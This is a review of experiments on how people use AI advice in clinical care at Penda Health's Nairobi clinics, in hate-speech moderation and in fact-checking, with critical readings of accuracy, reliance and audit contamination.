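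According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a registry site, three language models would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the color of the light. The raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 was also the model that gave the advice. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, green only if it was 100%, and orange for anything in between.

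Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a gain about half the size of the loss in the earlier trial, though the model and the doctors were different. The interval includes benefits too small to matter much. Because the doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, the trial cannot show whether the light alone would have been enough.

The light may also work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers created the test errors by altering a capable model's recommendations, and other capable models had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on a difficult case, the other models may well make the same one, and the doctor could then be reassured by the light when the recommendation is wrong. Repeating the test with ChatGPT's own errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

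The colour rule could also cause trouble in daily use. Because green requires complete confidence from every model, a lot of good advice might appear with an orange light, and doctors might learn to ignore the orange light. If the three models can reliably detect bad advice, a hospital could have them check the advice before the doctor sees it.

### AI Consult: checking the record in the background

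At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes in the background, so they get advice without having to ask for it. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship, and treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she had heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She said she would normally have sent the child home, but she credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

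The designers found that timing mattered a lot here too. They first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. So the check runs while she is still filling in the record. After some re-engineering, it took under three seconds on average.

Korom and colleagues studied the introduction of the tool at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians within each clinic to use it, and the analysis compares 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. It covers 20,589 visits with AI Consult and 18,990 without it, a total of 39,579, which is slightly below the paper's headline figure of 39,849. For clinicians without the tool, the software still ran and recorded the alerts it would have shown, so the researchers could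 see how often each group left a serious warning unresolved.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The error rates in this table cover the main period, from 1 March to 18 April, and are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
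|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The tool prevented many errors, but raters still found a significant treatment error in about half of the visits that used it. Two raters who read the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Such random disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created one. A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the written record. If the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, the ratings could have improved more than the care did. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where missing notes matter most.

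OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect well against bias, but an independent trial was still needed.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

AI Consult had much less effect in the first month, when it reduced treatment errors by 4.3%, a difference that could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate the software would have recorded for colleagues without it. They had to acknowledge each red alert, but many then carried on as before.

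Penda responded with coaching, and colleagues who used the tool well explained how it had helped them. Managers also told each clinician how often she left alerts unresolved and how she ranked against the others. By the end, that rate had fallen to 20% with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% without it. The software also improved over the same period, so the coaching may not account for the whole drop.

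This way of managing clinicians is risky because giving way to a wrong alert lowers a clinician's rate of unresolved alerts as much as correcting a real mistake does. The raters also found errors in 20.5% of diagnoses and 33.6% of treatments where the final signal was green. Nobody measured whether a green tick made clinicians less careful, as the absence of a mark seems to have done among the mammography readers.

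There was also some evidence of learning. The share of visits in which the first check of any kind produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. The clinicians with the tool seem to have begun avoiding some mistakes before it pointed them out, the opposite of the deskilling that people fear. But they still knew that the tool would check their notes. Penda would have to switch it off to show that the improvement lasts without it.

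### The randomised trial of patients' health

When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues followed up nearly all of its 9,691 patients. Its main outcome, treatment failure, included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

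The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, clinicians with AI Consult saw 1,088 trial patients and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjustment is meant to compare clinicians who worked under similar conditions, which is reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends on it. The adjusted estimate is equivalent to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

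The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that advises on all kinds of illness, many of them minor. Clinicians were free to ignore the tool, and the trial added no incentives to use it. The trial also began only four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some clinicians in the group without AI Consult had probably just spent weeks using it. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, the two groups would have been more alike than intended.

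The trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had no part in the design, analysis or decision to publish, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the trial's authors worked for Penda and held stock options in the company.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. They then judged whether the clinician had been right to follow it or not.

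| What the clinician did | Alerts | Panel thought this was justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 |

On this evidence, under-reliance was a much bigger problem than over-reliance. The doctors in Pakistan often accepted advice they should have questioned, while the clinicians in Nairobi often didn't follow advice that the panel thought they should have. A busy clinician may not have the time or equipment to act on every suggestion in an alert. Changing the plan also means more work, whereas accepting a diagnosis in a written test takes no extra effort.

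However, the panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. Its members saw the AI's advice, which could have influenced their view of the case. In the earlier study, where raters did not see the alerts, they found an error in only 46% of the diagnoses that ended with a red signal. The two results are not directly comparable, because the panel looked at all kinds of advice. A fairer test would ask experts to judge each case before they see the AI's advice.

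The experts preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult. However, patients with a fever were no more likely to receive the correct antibiotic treatment, and the tool did not improve diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

The independent panel traced no serious harm to the advice, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Seventeen patients in the group without the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 14 in the group with it. According to simulations the researchers commissioned, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events. They discussed extending their trial but decided against it because of the cost and practical difficulties.

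## Reviewing hate speech and abuse with AI labels and explanations

The researchers in Nairobi could find out two weeks later whether a patient had recovered. A content moderator compares a post with the platform's written policy and decides whether it stays up, but usually nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the decision was right.

Moderators also have little time and context for the doubtful cases that software passes to them. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, who took about 18 seconds per post. That leaves little time to find out who wrote it or what the conversation was about.

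### Deciding what counts as a correct answer

Researchers usually score a moderator's decision against labels from other people who have read the same post, and those people often disagree. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators who labelled posts for hate speech had a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Calabrese and colleagues also cite research in which non-professionals changed their minds about whether a post was toxic without learning anything new about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *HateBuffer* that when other researchers allowed for this inconsistency in a popular test of toxicity models, one model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing.

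The right answer can also depend on the platform's current policy and on who is speaking. When a platform rewrites its policy on slurs, some decisions that were correct under the old policy would be wrong under the new one. A slur that is an attack from one speaker may be a friendly greeting from a member of the group it names.

Calabrese and colleagues assume that the policy gives each post a single right answer, which is reasonable because a platform has to either remove a post or keep it. But they had to score Snapchat's moderators against labels from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, even though platforms treat their moderators' decisions as the truth. Without AI help, the moderators' scores ranged from 73% to 92%. The moderator who scored 73% may have been careless, or may have correctly applied Snapchat's rules to posts that the crowdworkers had judged by different rules.

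This makes "AI improved accuracy" a weaker claim in moderation than in medicine. Suppose that 100 posts include ten that quote abuse to complain about it, which the policy allows. The reference labels wrongly mark all ten as hate speech, as does a model trained on similar labels. A moderator who understands the policy clears the ten posts, which lowers her measured accuracy by ten points. If she sees the model's labels and follows them on all ten, her measured accuracy rises by ten points while her real accuracy falls by ten. Random mistakes in the reference labels would only add noise to the comparison, but mistakes that the labels share with the model raise her score when she copies it.

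### The cues that people and models weigh

For *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) created 210,000 synthetic posts that combined different user identities, slurs, swear words, topics and engagement figures. Each of 1,854 American adults read a policy resembling Twitter's, saw 15 random pairs of posts, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. Davidson then gave the same pairs to the AI models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

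People took a median of 11.2 seconds per pair, and about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one. This suggests that people judge by the worst word when they can, and look at the rest of the post only when the words are equally bad. The models also generated far more reasoning text on these pairs. Gemini was the only model whose reasoning Davidson could read. When both posts were equally offensive, its reasoning typically started by concluding that both broke the policy, then covered whether a post attacked a person or a group, who had written it, its topic and its engagement.

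The meaning of a slur can depend heavily on the author's identity, but it shouldn't depend on the post's popularity. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that GPT-4o took the author's race into account when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs, much as human annotators do. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* reports that larger models came close to human judgements overall, but that biases related to demographics and particular words remained.

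Other systems ignore context almost entirely. Fasching and Lelkes ran 1.3 million generated sentences through several moderation systems, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group, while some others gave more weight to the overall sentiment. The AI label a moderator sees can therefore depend on which company supplied it.

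Davidson suggests that platforms could send a post to a human reviewer when a model needs a lot of reasoning to judge it. This would pick out difficult posts, but people seem to find those posts difficult too. The experiment measured how long people took but not whether they were right, so it can't show whether human review would improve those decisions.

### Letting people decide when the model may act

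An earlier experiment in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) had people write rules in advance for when a toxicity model could act alone, instead of showing moderators a label on every post. Volunteer moderators on Reddit already used AutoModerator, a tool that can report every comment containing a chosen word. Under conditional delegation, the software reports a comment only if it contains the word and the model also rates it as toxic.

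The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers, and each wrote at least ten rules. They could all search real comments for a word, and everyone except the group without AI could also see how the model had rated the results. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind of text the model was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, a kind it was not trained on. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

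On Wikipedia, the crowdworkers' rules made the model more precise than it was alone, and more precise than plain keyword rules. On Reddit, the crowdworkers' rules again improved the model's precision but did not beat the keyword rules. A few slurs there were such reliable signs of abuse that reporting every comment containing them worked about as well as theirs.

Explanations did not improve the rules. Seeing a list of the words the model relied on most helped one group write rules faster. But many of them chose words from the list, including a common swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly. Taken together, this group's Reddit rules were less precise than those written by people who had no model.

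Precision is also only part of what a moderator needs, because a narrow set of rules can be very precise and still miss most of the abuse. Lai and colleagues accept this, arguing that volunteers can't deal with every toxic comment anyway and that false alarms waste their time. They had previously deployed a version of the model on a Reddit community, whose moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

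A later system, *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), sends posts to people when its models disagree. Three GPT-4o moderators judged 171 Korean posts, and people who were not native speakers decided the 28 on which the three disagreed. The system was right on 78% of all the posts, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. On the disputed posts, people were right 75% of the time and GPT-4o 43%. However, the three GPT-4o moderators all gave the same wrong answer on 31 other posts, which no person reviewed. These made up about four-fifths of the system's errors, so agreement between copies of the same model is weak evidence that they are right.

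### Explanations for professional moderators

Calabrese and colleagues tested whether explanations help moderators who make every decision themselves. Each of the 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three formats. One format showed only the post, another added the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and the third highlighted parts of the post and labelled their roles. For example, in "immigrants are parasites", "immigrants" would be labelled "target" and "are parasites" would be labelled "dehumanising comparison".

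The highlighted version saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Over 1,000 posts, this would save a moderator about 22 minutes out of five hours. The policy rule alone made no difference to speed, and most of the moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. With highlighting, nine moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. All three had seen the highlighted posts first and may still have been getting used to the unfamiliar posts, which came from a public dataset.

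Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on harmless posts or posts with a wrong explanation. This is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding because about 90% of the posts broke the policy. A moderator who removed everything would have scored about 90%, close to the best score anyone achieved without help.

The explanations also came from human annotators, with some errors added deliberately. Calabrese and colleagues used human annotations because the best available model for producing such highlights was too unreliable. Current language models may do better, but the experiment can't show how moderators would respond to the mistakes those models make. A misleading highlight could draw a moderator's attention away from the words that matter.

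### Softening the text to protect the reader

Park and colleagues used AI to change the post itself. Reading hate speech all day can cause lasting psychological harm, so their tool, HateBuffer, hides the name of the targeted group and uses GPT-4o to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. In one example, it replaced "downfall" with "embarrassing moment". In the full version, the moderator can click to reveal the original words.

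The 80 participants, 11 of whom had some experience as moderators, each judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. Each group of 20 used a different version. The share of harmless comments deleted is an approximation calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Version | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted (recall) | Harmless comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
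| Original text | 79% | 62% | 4% | 18 |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | 4% | 18 |
| Offensive phrases softened | 80% | 67% | 7% | 26 |
| Both, with the option to reveal | 79% | 71% | 13% | 25 |

Park and colleagues emphasise the higher recall in the last two groups, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. The calculated column supports a less favourable reading. People who used the full tool deleted more hateful comments but also more harmless ones, and their accuracy was no higher than with the original text. They seem to have become more willing to delete comments without getting better at recognising hate speech.

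The tool did not measurably protect the participants either. All four groups felt worse and more tired after the task, by similar amounts. Yet people who saw altered comments rated them as less hateful, and 75% of those who saw only the softened phrases said the feature had protected their well-being. This mismatch may have arisen because the softened versions took seven or eight minutes longer to review, so people spent more time with hateful material. A single session also can't show whether the tool would help somebody who does this work for months.

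Another risk of softening is that a poor paraphrase could turn a threat into a complaint, and moderators judge policy violations partly by the exact words. The researchers generated ten alternatives for each comment and picked the three that best preserved its meaning, but a platform could not check millions of posts this way.

### Do labels raise accuracy or only agreement?

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how far people adopt a language model's labels when several answers are plausible. In the study, 410 crowdworkers assigned themes, such as reasons for getting a COVID vaccine, to excerpts from community conversations. Like hate speech review, this task requires readers to apply written definitions to ambiguous text. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

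Without AI, the majority chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested for the main set of excerpts. When people saw the suggestions, the figure rose to 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. People reported more confidence in their work with GPT-4's suggestions, but they averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 without them. Some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were.

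Some of the added labels might be improvements, if the suggestions reminded people of themes they had overlooked. The study has no independent reference standard to test this. It does show that people's labels moved very far towards the model's, and a platform that measured only agreement would wrongly count all of that shift as better work.

The evidence is mixed. When the annotators for *More Than Sum of Its Parts* labeled 500 new posts without their usual AI hints, they agreed with each other almost as much as they did with hints (a kappa of 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them). If they had simply been copying the hints, agreement should have been much higher with them. But the researchers did not compare the annotators' labels with the hints, which would have been a more direct test.

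Planting errors in the AI's advice is a better way to separate accuracy from agreement with the AI. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law each one broke. The cases drew on German court decisions, a firmer reference standard than a vote among readers. One group received a single suggestion with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI. Those with AI received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

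| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

With these figures, arguments for and against would give better results overall if the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time. Below that, the single suggestion would do slightly better, though its 4.7-point advantage when the advice was correct could be due to chance. The single suggestion was also faster, at a median of 204 seconds against 236. This compares two kinds of advice, so it doesn't show whether either is better than none.

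Wrong advice did the most damage when it cited a closely related law, such as the ban on inciting crimes instead of the one on hate speech, and the least when it cited an irrelevant one. This is a problem for moderation because a capable model's errors are likely to be plausible. The study excluded participants who reported harmless posts, so it provides little evidence about whether AI advice leads people to report too much.

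### How agreement contaminates training data and audits

A platform keeps its moderators' decisions and may use them to train the next model or to check the current one. Both uses assume that the decisions are independent of the model.

Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 posts that quote abuse. Moderators working alone would clear 80 of them, but they clear only 30 when they see the model's label. The records then contain 70 confirmed violations instead of 20. An auditor who relies on them will conclude that 30% of these flags were false alarms, when unassisted moderators would have put the figure at 80%. If the company trains its next model on the same records, that model will learn from 70 examples that label quoted abuse as hate speech.

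Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect on audits by scoring GPT-4 with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own answers had not changed. The score for Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

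The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the community. People found only four excerpts in which somebody had based a vaccine decision on data when they worked alone, but 19 when they had GPT-4's suggestions. On a platform, the same effect could make a kind of abuse look several times more common after a software update.

Adding reviewers does not solve the problem if they all see the same label. In the study, all five people endorsed 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when working alone, but 38% when the suggestions were highlighted. Such agreement would normally be a sign that the labels are reliable.

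*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a workflow that keeps human judgement independent by having annotators label the text before they see the model's answer. The annotators look for clues about a speaker, such as whether he is vegetarian, and an expert then reviews the cases where they and the model disagree. The model caught some clues that people had missed, so the second look was useful. But reviewing only disagreements misses any mistake that the person and the model share. To find those, a platform would also need people to judge a random sample of posts without ever seeing the model's label.

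### The missing experiments with professional moderators

The only full-time professional moderators in these experiments were the 25 from Snapchat, and they saw human-made explanations. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here tested how professionals respond to a language model's labels on the posts they normally review. The participants were mostly crowdworkers and other members of the public.

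Professional moderators could respond quite differently from crowdworkers. They know the policy well, and wrong explanations did not measurably reduce the Snapchat moderators' accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence. But a moderator who spends 18 seconds per post judges about 200 an hour, and she may stop checking the AI's labels after weeks in which most were correct.

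A platform could test whether AI labels make moderators more accurate or only more likely to agree with the model. It would hide the label on a random share of posts in its ordinary queue, then have policy specialists judge a sample from both groups without seeing the label or the moderator's decision. The platform could also use the moderators' decisions on posts with hidden labels in its audits, since the labels could not have influenced them.

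## Fact-checking with AI: when to show the verdict and when to automate

Fact-checkers, like content moderators, have far more material than they can read. But their accuracy is easier to measure, because the truth of a factual claim, such as whether a bridge opened in 1932, doesn't depend on a platform's policy. Researchers have therefore used fact-checking to study which cases people should decide and how much of the AI's work to show them.

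### The accuracy people reach at each AI probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, approach both problems with a single curve. Suppose a well-calibrated AI system gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, and a person sees *x* before deciding. V(*x*) is the share of such statements that people get right. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when *x* is above 50% and false when it is below, so it is right with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, the larger of the two numbers. The rule is then:

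automate if V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}; otherwise show x to a person and let her decide

If the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, calling it true will be right nine times out of ten, so asking a person is worthwhile only if she would be right more often than that. Because the odds are 9 to 1, she should overrule the AI only on evidence that is more than nine times as common with false statements as with true ones. In the experiment, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI at every probability above 69%, so this case should be automated under the rule.

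When the AI's probability is 50%, its answer is no better than a coin toss, and any useful evidence a person finds will improve on it. People who saw this probability were right 62% of the time, so passing these cases to them raises accuracy by 12 percentage points.

A designer who knows V(*x*) doesn't need to know why people make mistakes. They may distrust the AI, overrate themselves or stop trying, and V(*x*) includes the effect of all three. But it has to be measured with people who saw the AI's probability, because their accuracy without it could be quite different.

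### Estimating the curve

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and other annotators checked against it. About 65% of the claims were true. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, supplied the probabilities without access to the internet. Participants could search the web and learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

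Across 45,030 judgements, participants were right 73.5% of the time. If they had copied GPT-4o, they would have been right 73.3% of the time. The figures are close because participants were more accurate than the AI where it was unsure and less accurate where it was confident. Automation was better when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%.

The curve was also roughly U-shaped. With a curve of this shape, making the AI's probability less precise never improves accuracy on average, so anyone who decides a case should see the exact figure. Suppose the AI gives half the cases a probability of 24% and the other half 81%. By the estimated curve, people who see the exact figures get 73% of the first group and 79% of the second right, an average of 76%. If they learn only that the average probability is about 52%, they get about 63% right.

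### Five policies put to the test

Agarwal and colleagues then used the curve to predict how well people would do under untested policies. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies. The times in the table are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
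|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
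| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted. The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people are told, and these participants knew only that about 65% of all the statements were true. But many statements on which GPT-4o was confident were also easy for people, so participants did better than they would have on statements that each really had a 65% chance of being true.

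The best policy beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points, which is a small synergy. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This is not surprising, since a probability close to 50% gives a person very little information.

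Asking people for their own answer first and combining it statistically with the AI's would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best possible combination would score 75.3%. If an organisation insists that people make every decision, though, showing them the AI's probability is useful. Doing so raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and a simple three-level signal worked just as well.

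### Too much faith in one's own evidence

Participants who did worse than they would have by copying the AI must have given its probability too little weight relative to their own evidence. They could have underrated the AI or overrated themselves, but overrating themselves mattered much more. Statements that participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time.

In the simplest version of the model, the one the chest X-ray experiment used, participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, when both should be 1. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI puts the odds at 4 to 1 that a statement is true, and a participant's own search points to odds of 3 to 1 that it is false. Weighted correctly, the two pieces of evidence make the statement 57% likely to be true. With the weights from the experiment, she would estimate 34% and wrongly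 call it false. If she corrected only the weight on her own evidence, her estimate would rise to just over 50% and she would get the right answer. If she corrected only the weight on the AI's evidence, it would rise to 41% and she would still be wrong.

Using a more flexible model, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists' main weighting error, by contrast, was to give the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the estimation method, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

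A designer might try to offset the under-use by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by reporting every probability of 75% or more as certainty. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7% if people kept responding as they did to honest figures. Once people learned what the exaggerated figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. Some of this is sensible, because a search is unlikely to overturn a confident and well-calibrated answer. The reduced effort did less damage here than overconfidence. The quality of participants' own evidence fell only slightly, most clearly on statements the AI rated below 25%, where that evidence alone would have given the right answer 2.7 points less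 often.

### What remains for people when the model improves

GPT-4o is now an old model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, is much better at this task. With web search, it correctly classified 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. Agarwal and colleagues combined its probabilities with the 2024 curve to estimate how much people could still improve the results.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, web search |
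|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases passed to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still receive about one case in seven, but this would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.3 points. Requiring them to decide every case would now lower it by more than 3 points.

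Even the small gain is probably an overestimate. The calculation assumes that amateurs would do as well on Sol's uncertain cases as on GPT-4o's, which nobody has tested with new participants. GPT-4o was uncertain about some statements because it could not look them up, and participants could. When Sol is still uncertain after searching the web, an amateur with a search engine is less likely to find evidence that Sol missed.

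Sol's score may also understate its ability. The researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that share held for all its supposed errors, Sol would be wrong on about 5% of statements. Wrong labels lower people's measured scores too, so correcting them would not necessarily change how much people add.

### From Wikipedia statements to moderation

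A moderation team could use this method, but it should not copy the thresholds of 33% and 69%. The experiment used politically neutral statements with settled answers, and participants received feedback after each one. Without such feedback, moderators have little chance to learn when to trust the AI over their own judgment.

People and AI also share more of their evidence in content moderation than in the fact-checking experiment, where people searched the web and GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training. Their answers in the experiment were only weakly correlated (0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones). A moderator and a model usually read the same post, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. The moderator may also count an offensive word twice, once when she reads the post and again through the model's probability, as the radiologists did with shadows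 on an X-ray. Her accuracy may then depend on more than the probability she sees, and the curve would predict it less well.

Some errors also do more harm than others, but the basic rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose a platform considers wrongly removing a post three times as bad as leaving up a violation. If a post has a 70% chance of breaking the rules, the expected harm is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for removing it and 0.7 for leaving it up. Software acting alone should leave this post up, even though it probably breaks the rules. The method can handle this if V(*x*) measures the expected harm from people's decisions instead of their accuracy.

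Professional moderators could also have a very different curve. Participants here took 47 seconds per statement, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on a post. A platform could estimate its own curve from ordinary work, as long as moderators see a calibrated score and policy specialists independently judge a sample of the cases. It would also need to send moderators some posts that software normally decides alone, because otherwise it would have no data on how well people handle high-confidence cases.

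### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

In that experiment, people saw only a number. A language model can also give a verdict, explain it and show the sources it found. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, compared these kinds of help using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each group, each judged 20 claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers.

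| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, participants who saw explanations were right 74% of the time and those who saw passages 73%, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. Participants took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than those who saw only the claim. Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly prevent this, even though participants took the time to read them.

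By these figures, explanations give better results than passages as long as the AI is wrong on fewer than about 30% of claims. ChatGPT was wrong on 22%, and today's models are more accurate. But copying ChatGPT's verdicts would have scored 78%, more than any group managed overall, so an AI accurate enough for its verdict to be good advice may well be accurate enough to decide without the person.

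The groups were small, so the figures for wrong verdicts are rough. Participants sometimes answered correctly despite a wrong explanation, and in about 41% of those cases they did so because they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation, for example, called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues when the verdict is wrong.

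### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind studied whether to show people an AI's evidence or its verdict when the AI is unsure, which is when human help is most useful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. It searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

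The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of online workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it scored 60.5% and the workers scored 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to the workers and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

In a second round, ten groups of about 70 people judged the uncertain sentences, with each group seeing different parts of the AI's output. The table shows three of the groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the published averages because Jain and colleagues report that effect only in log-odds.

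| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. On the sentences the AI got wrong, people scored about 16 points lower with its reasoning and verdicts added than with no help. Neither a confidence score nor a bonus for accuracy prevented this. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, so the AI seems to have helped by choosing the relevant passages.

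This also helps explain why GPT-4o's probability added almost nothing on uncertain cases in the other experiment. A probability near 50% doesn't help people decide whether a claim is true, but an AI that can't judge the claim reliably may still find the paragraph a person needs to judge it.

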